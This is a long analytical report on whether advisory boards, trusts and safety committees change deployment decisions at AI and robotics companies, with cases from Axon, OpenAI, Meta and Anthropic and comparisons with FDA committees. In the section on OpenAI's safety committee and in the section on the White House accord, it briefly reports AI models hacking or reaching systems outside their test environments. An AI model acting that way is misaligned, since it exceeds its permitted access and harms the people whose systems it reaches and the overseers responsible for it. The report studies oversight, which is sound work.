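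Some shareholders took up the members' complaint. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, submitted a proposal to stop developing the drones and argued that Smith's announcement showed a failure of self-governance. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had analysed, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. Advisers who resign can therefore help people who have a formal role in a company. At Axon, the resignations gave investors evidence that management had bypassed its own advisers.

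Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The company says the council advises on "a limited number of products per year". According to The Markup, an Axon executive vice president led the council, and a year after its launch the company's website did not include its reports or operating principles. The old board's reports were no longer on the site. Axon would not make council members available for interviews or say clearly whether they were advising on the drone.

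Axon still calls the council independent, most recently in *Grande Prairie Police Service Becomes First Agency in Canada*, a December 2026 press release that credits the council with guiding the design of the company's products. The council could have that influence, because a confidential panel can still persuade. Axon may also tell its members more than it told the old board, since it has less to fear from them. But without regular reports, the council can exert much less pressure. Axon lost most of its critics through the resignations, then designed the next panel in a way that made public disagreement less likely.

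The 2019 decision on face recognition lasted six years. On December 3, 2025, up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing Axon cameras with the technology, in what the Edmonton Police Service called the first such test in the world (*Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Whenever a camera was actively recording, the software compared faces in view with police photographs. One list contained 6,341 people flagged as violent, armed or otherwise risky, and another 724 people wanted for serious crimes. Officers on patrol received no alerts, and trained reviewers checked the possible matches afterwards.

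Smith described the trial as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He said Axon had continued its laboratory work since 2019, the technology had become significantly more accurate, and the rules for overseeing it were clearer. He said testing outside the United States would help Axon learn which safeguards it needed.

Describing the trial as research is a weak defence, because testing on a city's streets still exposes the public to the technology. The claim about accuracy is a better one, because the board had objected that face recognition was not reliable enough, and its conclusion could reasonably change if the technology improved. A board that persuades a company with a fact about current technology should expect the effect to last only while that fact remains true. An objection to scanning the faces of passers-by at all would still apply after the technology improved,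 but it might have been less likely to persuade Axon in 2019.

Friedman called a pilot "a great idea" but objected that Axon had not disclosed its evaluations, so outsiders could not check whether the technology had improved enough to answer the board's concerns. He also thought elected legislators should decide whether police may use it, and that Axon had simply found a force willing to go ahead. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy disproportionately for people with darker skin. It said that a human must review every match and that the trial would show what training reviewers need. On the evidence Axon has released, Friedman's complaint about disclosure is fair. The technology may be much better than in 2019, but the company is asking the public to accept this without the data.

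It is unclear whether Axon's new council advised on the trial. If the old board had still existed, it could have asked for the evaluations and published its opinion before the cameras went live. Both sides of the model had probably moved in favour of going ahead, because a more accurate product is worth more to Axon and the company no longer had a board that would routinely publish its objections.

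Public bodies provided most of the remaining oversight. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval before starting the trial. The police replied that the rules required them only to submit a privacy assessment, which they did on the day they announced it. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objections because it was only a test.

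A "critical fault" stopped the trial system from matching faces for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. It is unclear whether they got them. The commission's chair said the police would issue a report before taking any further action, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Outsiders therefore still can't tell how often the cameras picked out the wrong person, the question the 2019 board would most have wanted answered.

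### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI had fewer ways to exert pressure than Axon's first board. Its members are mostly researchers in psychology, mental health and child development. OpenAI promised them regular meetings with its teams and said it would share the results, but did not mention any right for the council to publish its advice.

OpenAI said that some council members had influenced details of ChatGPT's parental controls. It had consulted them individually before it formally created the council. They helped it decide which controls to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the message that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. The members seem to have persuaded OpenAI under favourable conditions, since it had asked for help with something it already wanted to do.

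The council soon faced a much harder case. OpenAI announced the council's members on October 14, 2025, and hours later chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not warned OpenAI's employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The council had held its first session the previous week. It is unclear whether the plan came up there, but even if it did, the council had little time to consider it before Altman publicly committed to it.

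When OpenAI briefed the council on its planned "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

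Figures supported the objection about minors. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access. OpenAI's employees also had concerns, including compulsive use and chats that grew steadily more extreme. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company also limited the planned launch to text, but there is no evidence that it did so because of the council.

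OpenAI had first planned to release adult mode in December 2025 and then in early 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, but insisted that the feature was still coming. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part.

On March 26, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The company wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The council's first objection, which The Wall Street Journal had already made public, concerned a similar subject.

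However, the advisers were only one of three groups that pushed back, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that employees questioned whether erotica fitted OpenAI's mission, and that investors thought the risks were too great for the likely reward. The investors were in effect comparing *g* with the expected cost, and OpenAI had reason to listen to them because it needed their money.

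OpenAI also reportedly had trouble retraining models that had learned to avoid erotic material and keeping illegal content out of their replies (Engadget, *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*). The company was cutting side projects at the time and closed its Sora video generator the same week. It might have dropped adult mode that month even if the council had said nothing.

OpenAI changed its mind two months after the council objected in private, by which time the objection had leaked and groups with more leverage had raised similar concerns. The leak probably increased the pressure, since a unanimous warning from experts OpenAI had chosen itself was embarrassing and hard to dismiss as uninformed. But the first delay, in early March, appears to have come before the Journal's report, so bad publicity about the council's advice probably did not cause it.

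A board that relies on leaks cannot choose when to apply pressure. The council's warning became public about two months after the January briefing, which might have been too late if OpenAI had launched on schedule. Leaks can also damage trust, because executives may suspect the members even if none of them was responsible. OpenAI announced the council with eight members, but by June 2026 its page listed six. It is unclear why the other two had gone, so their absence is not evidence of a protest.

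OpenAI has not permanently abandoned adult mode. In September 2026 it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. Better age checks may reduce the technical problems, just as face recognition became more accurate after 2019. If OpenAI revives the feature, the objection about minors will be weaker than it was in January, and the council will have to rely more on its argument about emotional dependence.

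## What changes when a board's decisions are binding

OpenAI's well-being council unanimously objected to adult mode, but the company was still free to launch it. If the council's decisions had been binding, OpenAI would have needed its permission. Companies rarely give outsiders this power. The few that have done so limited it to small decisions, gave it to people who are also directors, or kept a way to take it back.

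### Why directors keep the final say

Delaware law makes directors responsible for running a company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains how they answer to its stockholders. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who hires the staff. A panel of outside experts is not part of this chain of authority. If directors promised to obey such a panel on everything, they would give up judgement that the law expects them to exercise, and a stockholder could challenge the promise in court.

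The most secure way to give a panel power is through the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state. Section 141 allows a charter to make exceptions to the directors' control and to give some of their powers to other people. Directors normally can't amend a charter without a stockholder vote, so a new chief executive who disliked the panel could not abolish it alone. But founders and investors must first agree to the arrangement, and most have little reason to.

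A contract is an easier way to make a board's decisions binding. According to Schuett and colleagues, a company can sign one with a legally separate board, and the contract can set penalties for ignoring the board's decisions. It can also let the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. But the board can't force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breaking the contract.

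A binding contract therefore raises the expected cost of ignoring a board, much as publicity does. In the earlier model of pressure, a hypothetical release was worth an extra $30 million, and the company went ahead because the expected cost of publicity was only $19 million. A contractual penalty of $5 million would bring the total to $24 million, and the company would still go ahead. A penalty of $15 million would bring it to $34 million, more than the release was worth, so the company would follow the board's decision. The board would also need enough money to sue, since executives have little to fear from a penalty that nobody can afford to enforce.

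Outsiders can also gain formal authority by becoming directors, or through a trust whose shares let it elect directors. Directors vote on every matter before the board, but they also owe duties to the company and its stockholders. Unless the charter changes those duties, they can't consider only public safety, as an adviser can.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2019 after several crises. The board makes binding rulings on whether individual posts should stay up and non-binding recommendations about Meta's policies. Because the same members do both with the same funding, the board is a useful test of what formal authority adds.

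Meta pays the members indirectly, through a trust it funds in advance. Schuett and colleagues explain that the trust funds a limited liability company, which hires the members. But Meta appointed the trustees and can decline to provide more money when the funds run out.

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. Meta has to carry out the board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law. By the board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

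In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also made a non-binding recommendation that Meta suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

An adoption rate of 75% is high for advice that a company can ignore, but it probably overstates the board's influence. The figure includes partial adoption, and the people who did the counting have an interest in the result. Members may also avoid recommending things they expect Meta to reject. About 75 recommendations were not adopted even in part, and these could include the most important ones.

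Meta's Oversight Board may have changed more through its advice than through its binding rulings. A ruling decides what happens to one post, and sometimes to identical copies. A recommendation can change how Meta treats millions of posts, but Meta is free to reject it.

Meta used that freedom in January 2025, when it ended its US programme of fact-checking by outside organisations and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. These were policy changes, so the board could not block them. In rulings that April, after the new rules had been in force for months, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and urged it to assess their effects on human rights. The board's authority over individual posts gave it no more say in this decision than Axon's ethics board had over the drone announcement.

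### Should AI companies copy it?

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, proposed in July 2026 that AI companies set up similar bodies. They were responding to a blog post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for legislation and stronger self-governance. They argue that laws take years to pass, and by then companies have moved on to the next generation of technology.

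Under the proposal, each body would have funding that the company cannot take back, and members with fixed, staggered terms whom the company can remove only for cause. It would judge specific decisions against standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, such as a published constitution or international human rights law, and publish its reasoning. Some of its decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

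Most of this would also help an advisory board. The case for binding power is less straightforward because AI releases differ from posts in several ways.

A binding board for AI would have to rule before a model is released. The Oversight Board usually rules after Meta has decided whether to leave a post up or take it down. If the board disagrees, Meta can reverse the decision, and the delay often does limited harm. But a ruling against an AI model that has already helped someone attack a computer network would come too late. To rule before release, an AI board would need early access to test results and people who could interpret them.

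A board with binding authority over an AI company would also need a standard to apply. Meta's Oversight Board can compare a post with the company's rules on what users may post, but Schuett and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to define an acceptable level of risk from an AI system. Human rights law can help with questions about surveillance or censorship, but it offers little guidance on whether a 1% chance that a model evades its safeguards is too high.

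Competition can also limit what a binding board can achieve. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that bodies able to override investors for the sake of a company's mission would do society little good if only one or two AI companies had them, because rivals would rush to take the opportunities those companies gave up. This objection is weaker when a delay is short or the danger would mainly hurt the company's own customers, and stronger when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

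Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance, and call the Oversight Board a work in progress. But they leave open which AI decisions should be binding. A company could faithfully copy Meta's model by letting an outside board rule on individual complaints about its chatbot while executives kept full control over releases.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

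OpenAI has given power over releases to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so its members are directors of the nonprofit rather than outside advisers. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter).

OpenAI's safety committee could already delay a release in 2024, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured stronger terms in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. The committee can now require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

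The company's charter also requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity when they decide safety and security questions, and not stockholders' financial interests, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). In the model of pressure, this means they must leave out the company's gain from a release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

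This arrangement is weak because the two boards have nearly the same members. After the restructuring, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. If the Foundation's directors used their power to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. In *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argues that this overlap undermines that power.

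Delaware required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, OpenAI announced Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board and the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. If Kolter has also stayed off the company's board, Christiano's appointment brings the number of Foundation directors who are not on it to two.

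Christiano is unusually well qualified for the job. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit that works on it. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. In 2024 OpenAI listed the committee's members as a technology executive, a retired general, a former corporate lawyer and Kolter. Christiano's appointment therefore gave the committee a second member, besides Kolter, who could question researchers about technical details.

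OpenAI has described one review in some detail. In 2024 the committee examined the results of safety tests on the company's o1 model and the criteria the company had used to judge whether the model was ready for release. OpenAI released the model, and its account mentions no change that the committee required. The committee's power may still have had an effect, because engineers who know that a committee can stop a release have a reason to fix problems before it meets. In that case, outsiders would see only an approval.

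However, the committee can act only on what it knows. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The power to halt releases is of little use if executives don't pass warnings like these on to the committee. An advisory board has the same problem, but the committee can require managers to report to it.

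### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its trust a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, rather than power over its products. The trust's five members have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the number of directors the trust would elect was to grow, from one of five to two and then three. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority on a board that by then had seven members.

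The trust cannot itself block a release or dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trust thought a planned release was reckless, it could advise against it and remind the directors it had appointed of the company's mission. If they went ahead anyway, the trust could replace them. New directors might then withdraw the model or choose a more cautious chief executive, but this would take time, and a release can happen in a day. Anthropic says it does not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions and wants it to concentrate on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks.

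Anthropic's trustees also advise the company's board and leadership. Their advice probably carries more weight than that of an ordinary advisory board, such as Aurora's, because a director who repeatedly ignores the trustees could lose their seat.

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust, and change or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and expect it to make trustees more cautious. That caution protects investors from reckless decisions but may also discourage the trustees from making necessary ones.

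Under Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, a company owned by its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If those votes count towards the supermajority needed to use the failsafe, outside investors could never use it without the founders, who would be best placed to protect the trust or to end it.

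Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and few people understand the stockholders' power to override it. Short terms might matter less here than on a board whose members the company reappoints, because the trustees elect their own successors. The secrecy is harder to defend, because anyone deciding how far to rely on the trust needs to know exactly who can overrule it.

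| Body | What it can decide | Source of its power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Whether individual posts stay up | Agreement with Meta | Only advises on policy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Whether a release needs more safeguards or must stop | Its place on the Foundation's board and terms agreed with two states | Depends on managers for information |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the seats on the board of directors | Special class of stock | Stockholders can change or end it |

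### The dismissal that OpenAI's board could not sustain

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had more authority than any of these bodies. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, investors could not remove them, and they had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. When they did, about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. All but one of the other directors eventually left.

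OpenAI's board had undisputed formal authority, but that was not enough. More than 90% of the company's employees were prepared to resign, which would have left the directors in control of an organisation with hardly anyone to run it. Google's employees had used similar leverage in 2019 against a council with no power, and it worked just as well against OpenAI's directors, who had all the legal power they needed.

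The directors also did little to persuade anyone, though they needed employees to accept the decision. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples, so employees had to choose between an executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. A detailed explanation might not have saved the decision, because many employees held a financial stake in the company and the crisis threatened its value.

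Accounts differ on how far the dismissal was about safety. Fried and Reiter write that safety was apparently one of the reasons. In its summary of a later investigation by an outside law firm, OpenAI instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety. If the summary is right, the case is weaker evidence about safety oversight, but still just as good evidence about the limits of legal power.

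Critics usually worry that people appointed to protect a company's mission will do too little because investors and employees will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own cause. At OpenAI, most of the directors who had tried to remove Altman lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies.

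Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the company's Israeli licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and heavy losses for Unilever followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

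Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small sample. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. The directors at Ben & Jerry's settled their disagreements with Unilever in private for about two decades before 2021. They may have won many concessions then simply because both sides knew the directors could cause trouble. If so, judging this kind of authority by its public disputes leaves out the years when it worked.

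Dismissing a popular chief executive is much more drastic than delaying a product, so the 2023 crisis is a poor guide to how OpenAI's employees would respond to a delay. They might well accept a three-month delay to a model, particularly if some of them had asked for it. The crisis does suggest that the Safety and Security Committee would be wise to explain a decision to the staff before relying on its right to make it. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried as doubting that OpenAI's current directors face any tighter constraints than their predecessors did. Fried doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure should still work when different people run it.

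### What is voluntary in the White House accord

Under the White House accord of September 2026, committees of directors are to read the outside auditors' reports and make sure managers fix any problems. The companies' controls should, among other things, stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

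President Trump called the "super intelligence" accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Companies could also decline to join, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The companies that did sign kept much of their discretion. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor will examine. An embedded assessor might qualify as an auditor. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could eventually make the audits comparable. For now, both a company that commissions a thorough investigation and one that commissions a brief check of its paperwork could comply with the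 accord.

The timetable agreed in December firmly commits the companies to hiring auditors and sets a deadline of January 31, 2027, for minimum internal standards. But the companies only "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could release several models during its first audit.

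The auditors will have no power to delay any of those releases. The committees might have that power, because their members are directors and a board can delegate its authority to them. The committees are the most promising part of the accord, since few AI companies had a board risk committee in 2025. Anthropic already has one for safety and risk, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Under the accord, each company decides whether its committee can stop a release or only ask questions about it.

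Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", and its text allows for turning the measures into law later. Until then, the companies' older promises may constrain them more than the accord does. OpenAI could skip the January review without breaking any law, but abolishing its Safety and Security Committee would break commitments it made to the attorneys general of two states.

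## Evidence on whether advisory boards improve deployment decisions

Showing that an advisory board has made a company's products safer requires evidence that the board changed a deployment decision and that the new decision was better than the one it replaced. This is much harder than checking whether a company has kept a promise to hire an auditor.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that a board changed a decision would be a written record of what the company intended before it heard the board's advice. If managers planned to release a product in March, the board objected, and they postponed the release without learning anything else in the meantime, the board probably caused the delay. No AI or robotics company appears to have published such records, though managers could easily create them by writing down their intended decision before each meeting.

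Even complete records of the decisions a board changed would not show that the changes were improvements. Suppose a board changes ten decisions in a year. Seven of the changes prevent one injury each, but the other three delay safety features that would have prevented two injuries each. Together, the ten changes prevent a net total of one injury (7 − 6).

A company could measure the benefit by choosing at random which releases to send to its board, but it would need many releases. Suppose 10% of releases cause a serious incident without the board's advice and 5% do with it. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 435 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that releases an update every week would take nearly 17 years to fill both groups. Comparing companies with and without boards would be quicker, but careful companies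 may be more likely to appoint boards.

Companies also tend to appoint boards after accidents, as Uber did. Suppose a company averages two serious incidents a year, has six in one year and then appoints a board. It will probably have fewer incidents the next year whatever the board does, because six is well above its average. It will probably also have hired safety staff and rewritten its procedures, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the board.

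Confidentiality hides both the advice and the company's response. Microsoft's AETHER committee, an internal group that advises the company's leaders on AI, wrote reports on concerns that employees raised through a special phone line. According to a case study summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the committee never published an official objection, but it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat. That conversation may or may not have led executives to change a product.

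The hardest problem in measuring a board's effect is that it may recommend what the company already planned to do. If a board recommended only what managers had already decided, the company would adopt every recommendation without the board having changed any decision. Meta's high adoption rate for its Oversight Board's recommendations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what Meta had planned.

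No published study appears to have measured whether advisory boards change deployment decisions at AI or self-driving companies. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues called AI ethics boards "understudied". The work they found dealt mostly with the boards' purpose, their practical difficulties and individual cases.

The closest research is on employees, not advisory boards. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics and on observations of industry workshops and training. These workers relied on persuasion and diplomacy, and they met resistance even though most colleagues responded well to their goals. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines how effective such staff are at influencing product decisions. An outside board would probably face some of the same resistance. Friendly colleagues are a poor sign that a product will change, so a board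 that judges its influence by how politely managers listen could badly overestimate it.

### Grading the AI and robotics cases

There is no systematic study, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The table grades each case by how likely the board is to have made a difference. In a "strong" case, the company changed course soon after the board acted, and no other explanation seems sufficient. In a "moderate" case, the board probably contributed, but the company had other reasons or the evidence comes mainly from people with a stake in the case. In a "weak" case, the company might well have done the same without the board.

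| Board | Decision at stake | Advice given | What the company did | Case for a counterfactual effect | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving board | How to test after the Tempe crash | Not public | No known response | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aurora's board | Launch of driverless trucks | Not public | Launched in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepMind Health's panel | Security and design of Streams | Fix security flaws and make the app clearer | Made some changes and promised others | Strong, but for details of a product | Unclear after the panel ended |
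| Google's council | Face recognition policy | None, as it never met | Closed the council | None | No effect |
| Axon's first board | Face recognition on body cameras | Against | Agreed in 2019 | Moderate | For six years, until the Edmonton trial |
| Axon's first board | Tool that collected social media data | Not published in detail | Withdrew the tool | Moderate, on the members' word | Unclear |
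| Axon's first board | Taser drone | Against even a limited pilot | Announced a larger plan, then paused it when nine members resigned | None for the advice, strong for the resignations | Partly, as Axon was still exploring the drone in 2023 |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Parental controls | Which controls to build first and how to word alerts | Used some of the advice | Moderate, on OpenAI's word | Unclear |
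| OpenAI's well-being council | Adult mode | Unanimously against | Shelved it two months later | Weak | No launch date as of September 2026 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Content policies | More than 300 recommendations | Adopted about 75% at least in part | Unclear without Meta's earlier plans | Varies |

Boards have the best record on details that a company can change easily. The only strong case of a board influencing a deployment decision is Axon's pause, and members had to resign to get it. The two boards that advised on vehicles, where a bad decision can kill someone within seconds, can't be evaluated.

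The grades cover only whether a board changed a decision. Nobody knows how many people Axon's drones would have saved or hurt, because Axon never sold any. There is also no count of the false matches that police avoided during the six years when Axon's cameras had no face recognition. The changes to Streams are the most likely to have been improvements, since a nurse who doesn't know that a phone has lost its signal could miss an urgent alert, but no one appears to have measured whether patients did better.

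Some other fields have used advisers without authority for decades and keep much better records.

### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Before deciding, it can put questions to a committee of outside medical and scientific experts and representatives of patients, communities and industry. The committee usually votes, but the FDA is free to reject its advice. The law requires the committee's meetings to be open to the public except in rare circumstances.

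Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings that the FDA's committees on human drugs held from 2010 to 2021, apart from two on controlled substances. They compared each committee's majority vote, as recorded in the minutes, with what the FDA had done one year later and by November 30, 2022. Committees voted on whether to approve a new drug at 219 of the meetings, favouring approval at 149, opposing it at 66 and tying at four.

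| | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The later figures exclude eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. Agreement was also 88% across all types of vote, including new uses for existing drugs and safety measures such as stronger warnings. The FDA followed 23 of the 26 votes on safety measures, and in the other three cases it declined to take the action its advisers wanted.

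The overall rate hardly changes between the two dates, but the main type of disagreement does. After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 the FDA had not approved a drug that its advisers supported. By November 2022 there were 25, and in 20 the FDA had approved a drug that they had opposed. A negative vote therefore looks more like a delay than a veto. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

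In many of these cases new evidence may have arrived during the wait, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its committee. But the FDA usually approved these drugs without consulting the advisers again. The six times it went back to a committee that had voted no, the committee then voted yes and the FDA approved the drug. With selinexor and olaparib, advisers had voted to wait for results from further trials, and the FDA approved both drugs before those results were available.

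An agreement rate of 86% does not by itself show that the committees influenced the FDA. Both favoured approval more often than not, so the votes and decisions would have matched in about 55% of cases even if they had been unrelated. The rest of the agreement could arise because both groups read the same evidence. Suppose that each drug either deserves approval or doesn't, and that the FDA's staff and the committee each independently judge this correctly 93% of the time. They would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 87% of cases, about the rate the study found.

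Daval and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that the FDA may often find its advisers convincing, that advisers may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise committees in ways that favour the decision it wants. They regard the consistent agreement as a sign that committees play a key role. That may be right, but we can't tell from the study which of the three explanations is correct.

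The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. According to an earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. A high rate of agreement with the committees means less if the agency consults them about fewer drugs. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, argues that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. That motive is an inference, although the decline in meetings is well documented. Other explanations are possible, since meetings are expensive and slow and the FDA may have relied more on its own staff.

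A vote can also hide considerable doubt. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for members who said they had struggled to choose between yes and no. A narrow vote by hesitant members counts as one recommendation in the statistics, the same as a confident unanimous vote.

An AI company could copy several of these practices by putting a precise question to its board before a release, such as whether a new feature's benefits outweigh its risks for teenagers, and publishing the vote, the reasons and the evidence. Rejecting advice is riskier when the vote is public. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it, the controversy damaged the agency's reputation. But no law requires an AI company to hold its board's meetings in public, and a company that publishes votes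 by choice can stop when they become awkward.

The comparison is also weaker because the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews. It may want to approve a medicine quickly, but it doesn't lose revenue by waiting. An AI company, like a drugmaker, can lose revenue when a release is delayed. A drugmaker still can't ignore a negative vote, because it needs permission from an agency that usually follows its advisers' recommendations, whereas most AI companies can release a product without anyone's permission. The FDA's record therefore probably overstates how often an AI company would follow similar advice.

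The study also did not measure whether patients were healthier because the FDA followed the advice. A 700-day wait can lead to deaths if the drug works, but it protects people if the drug is useless or dangerous. To judge the advice, researchers would have to track patients' health as well as drug approvals.

### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Doctors running a clinical trial need to know if the treatment is hurting people, but they could bias the results if they watched the figures as they came in. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent experts who examine the results while the trial is under way. The committee can advise the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, to continue, change or stop it. In many trials, the sponsor does not have to follow this advice. Sponsors are widely thought to follow advice to stop. Trial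 protocols don't show how often this happens, but they give good reasons why refusing would be difficult.

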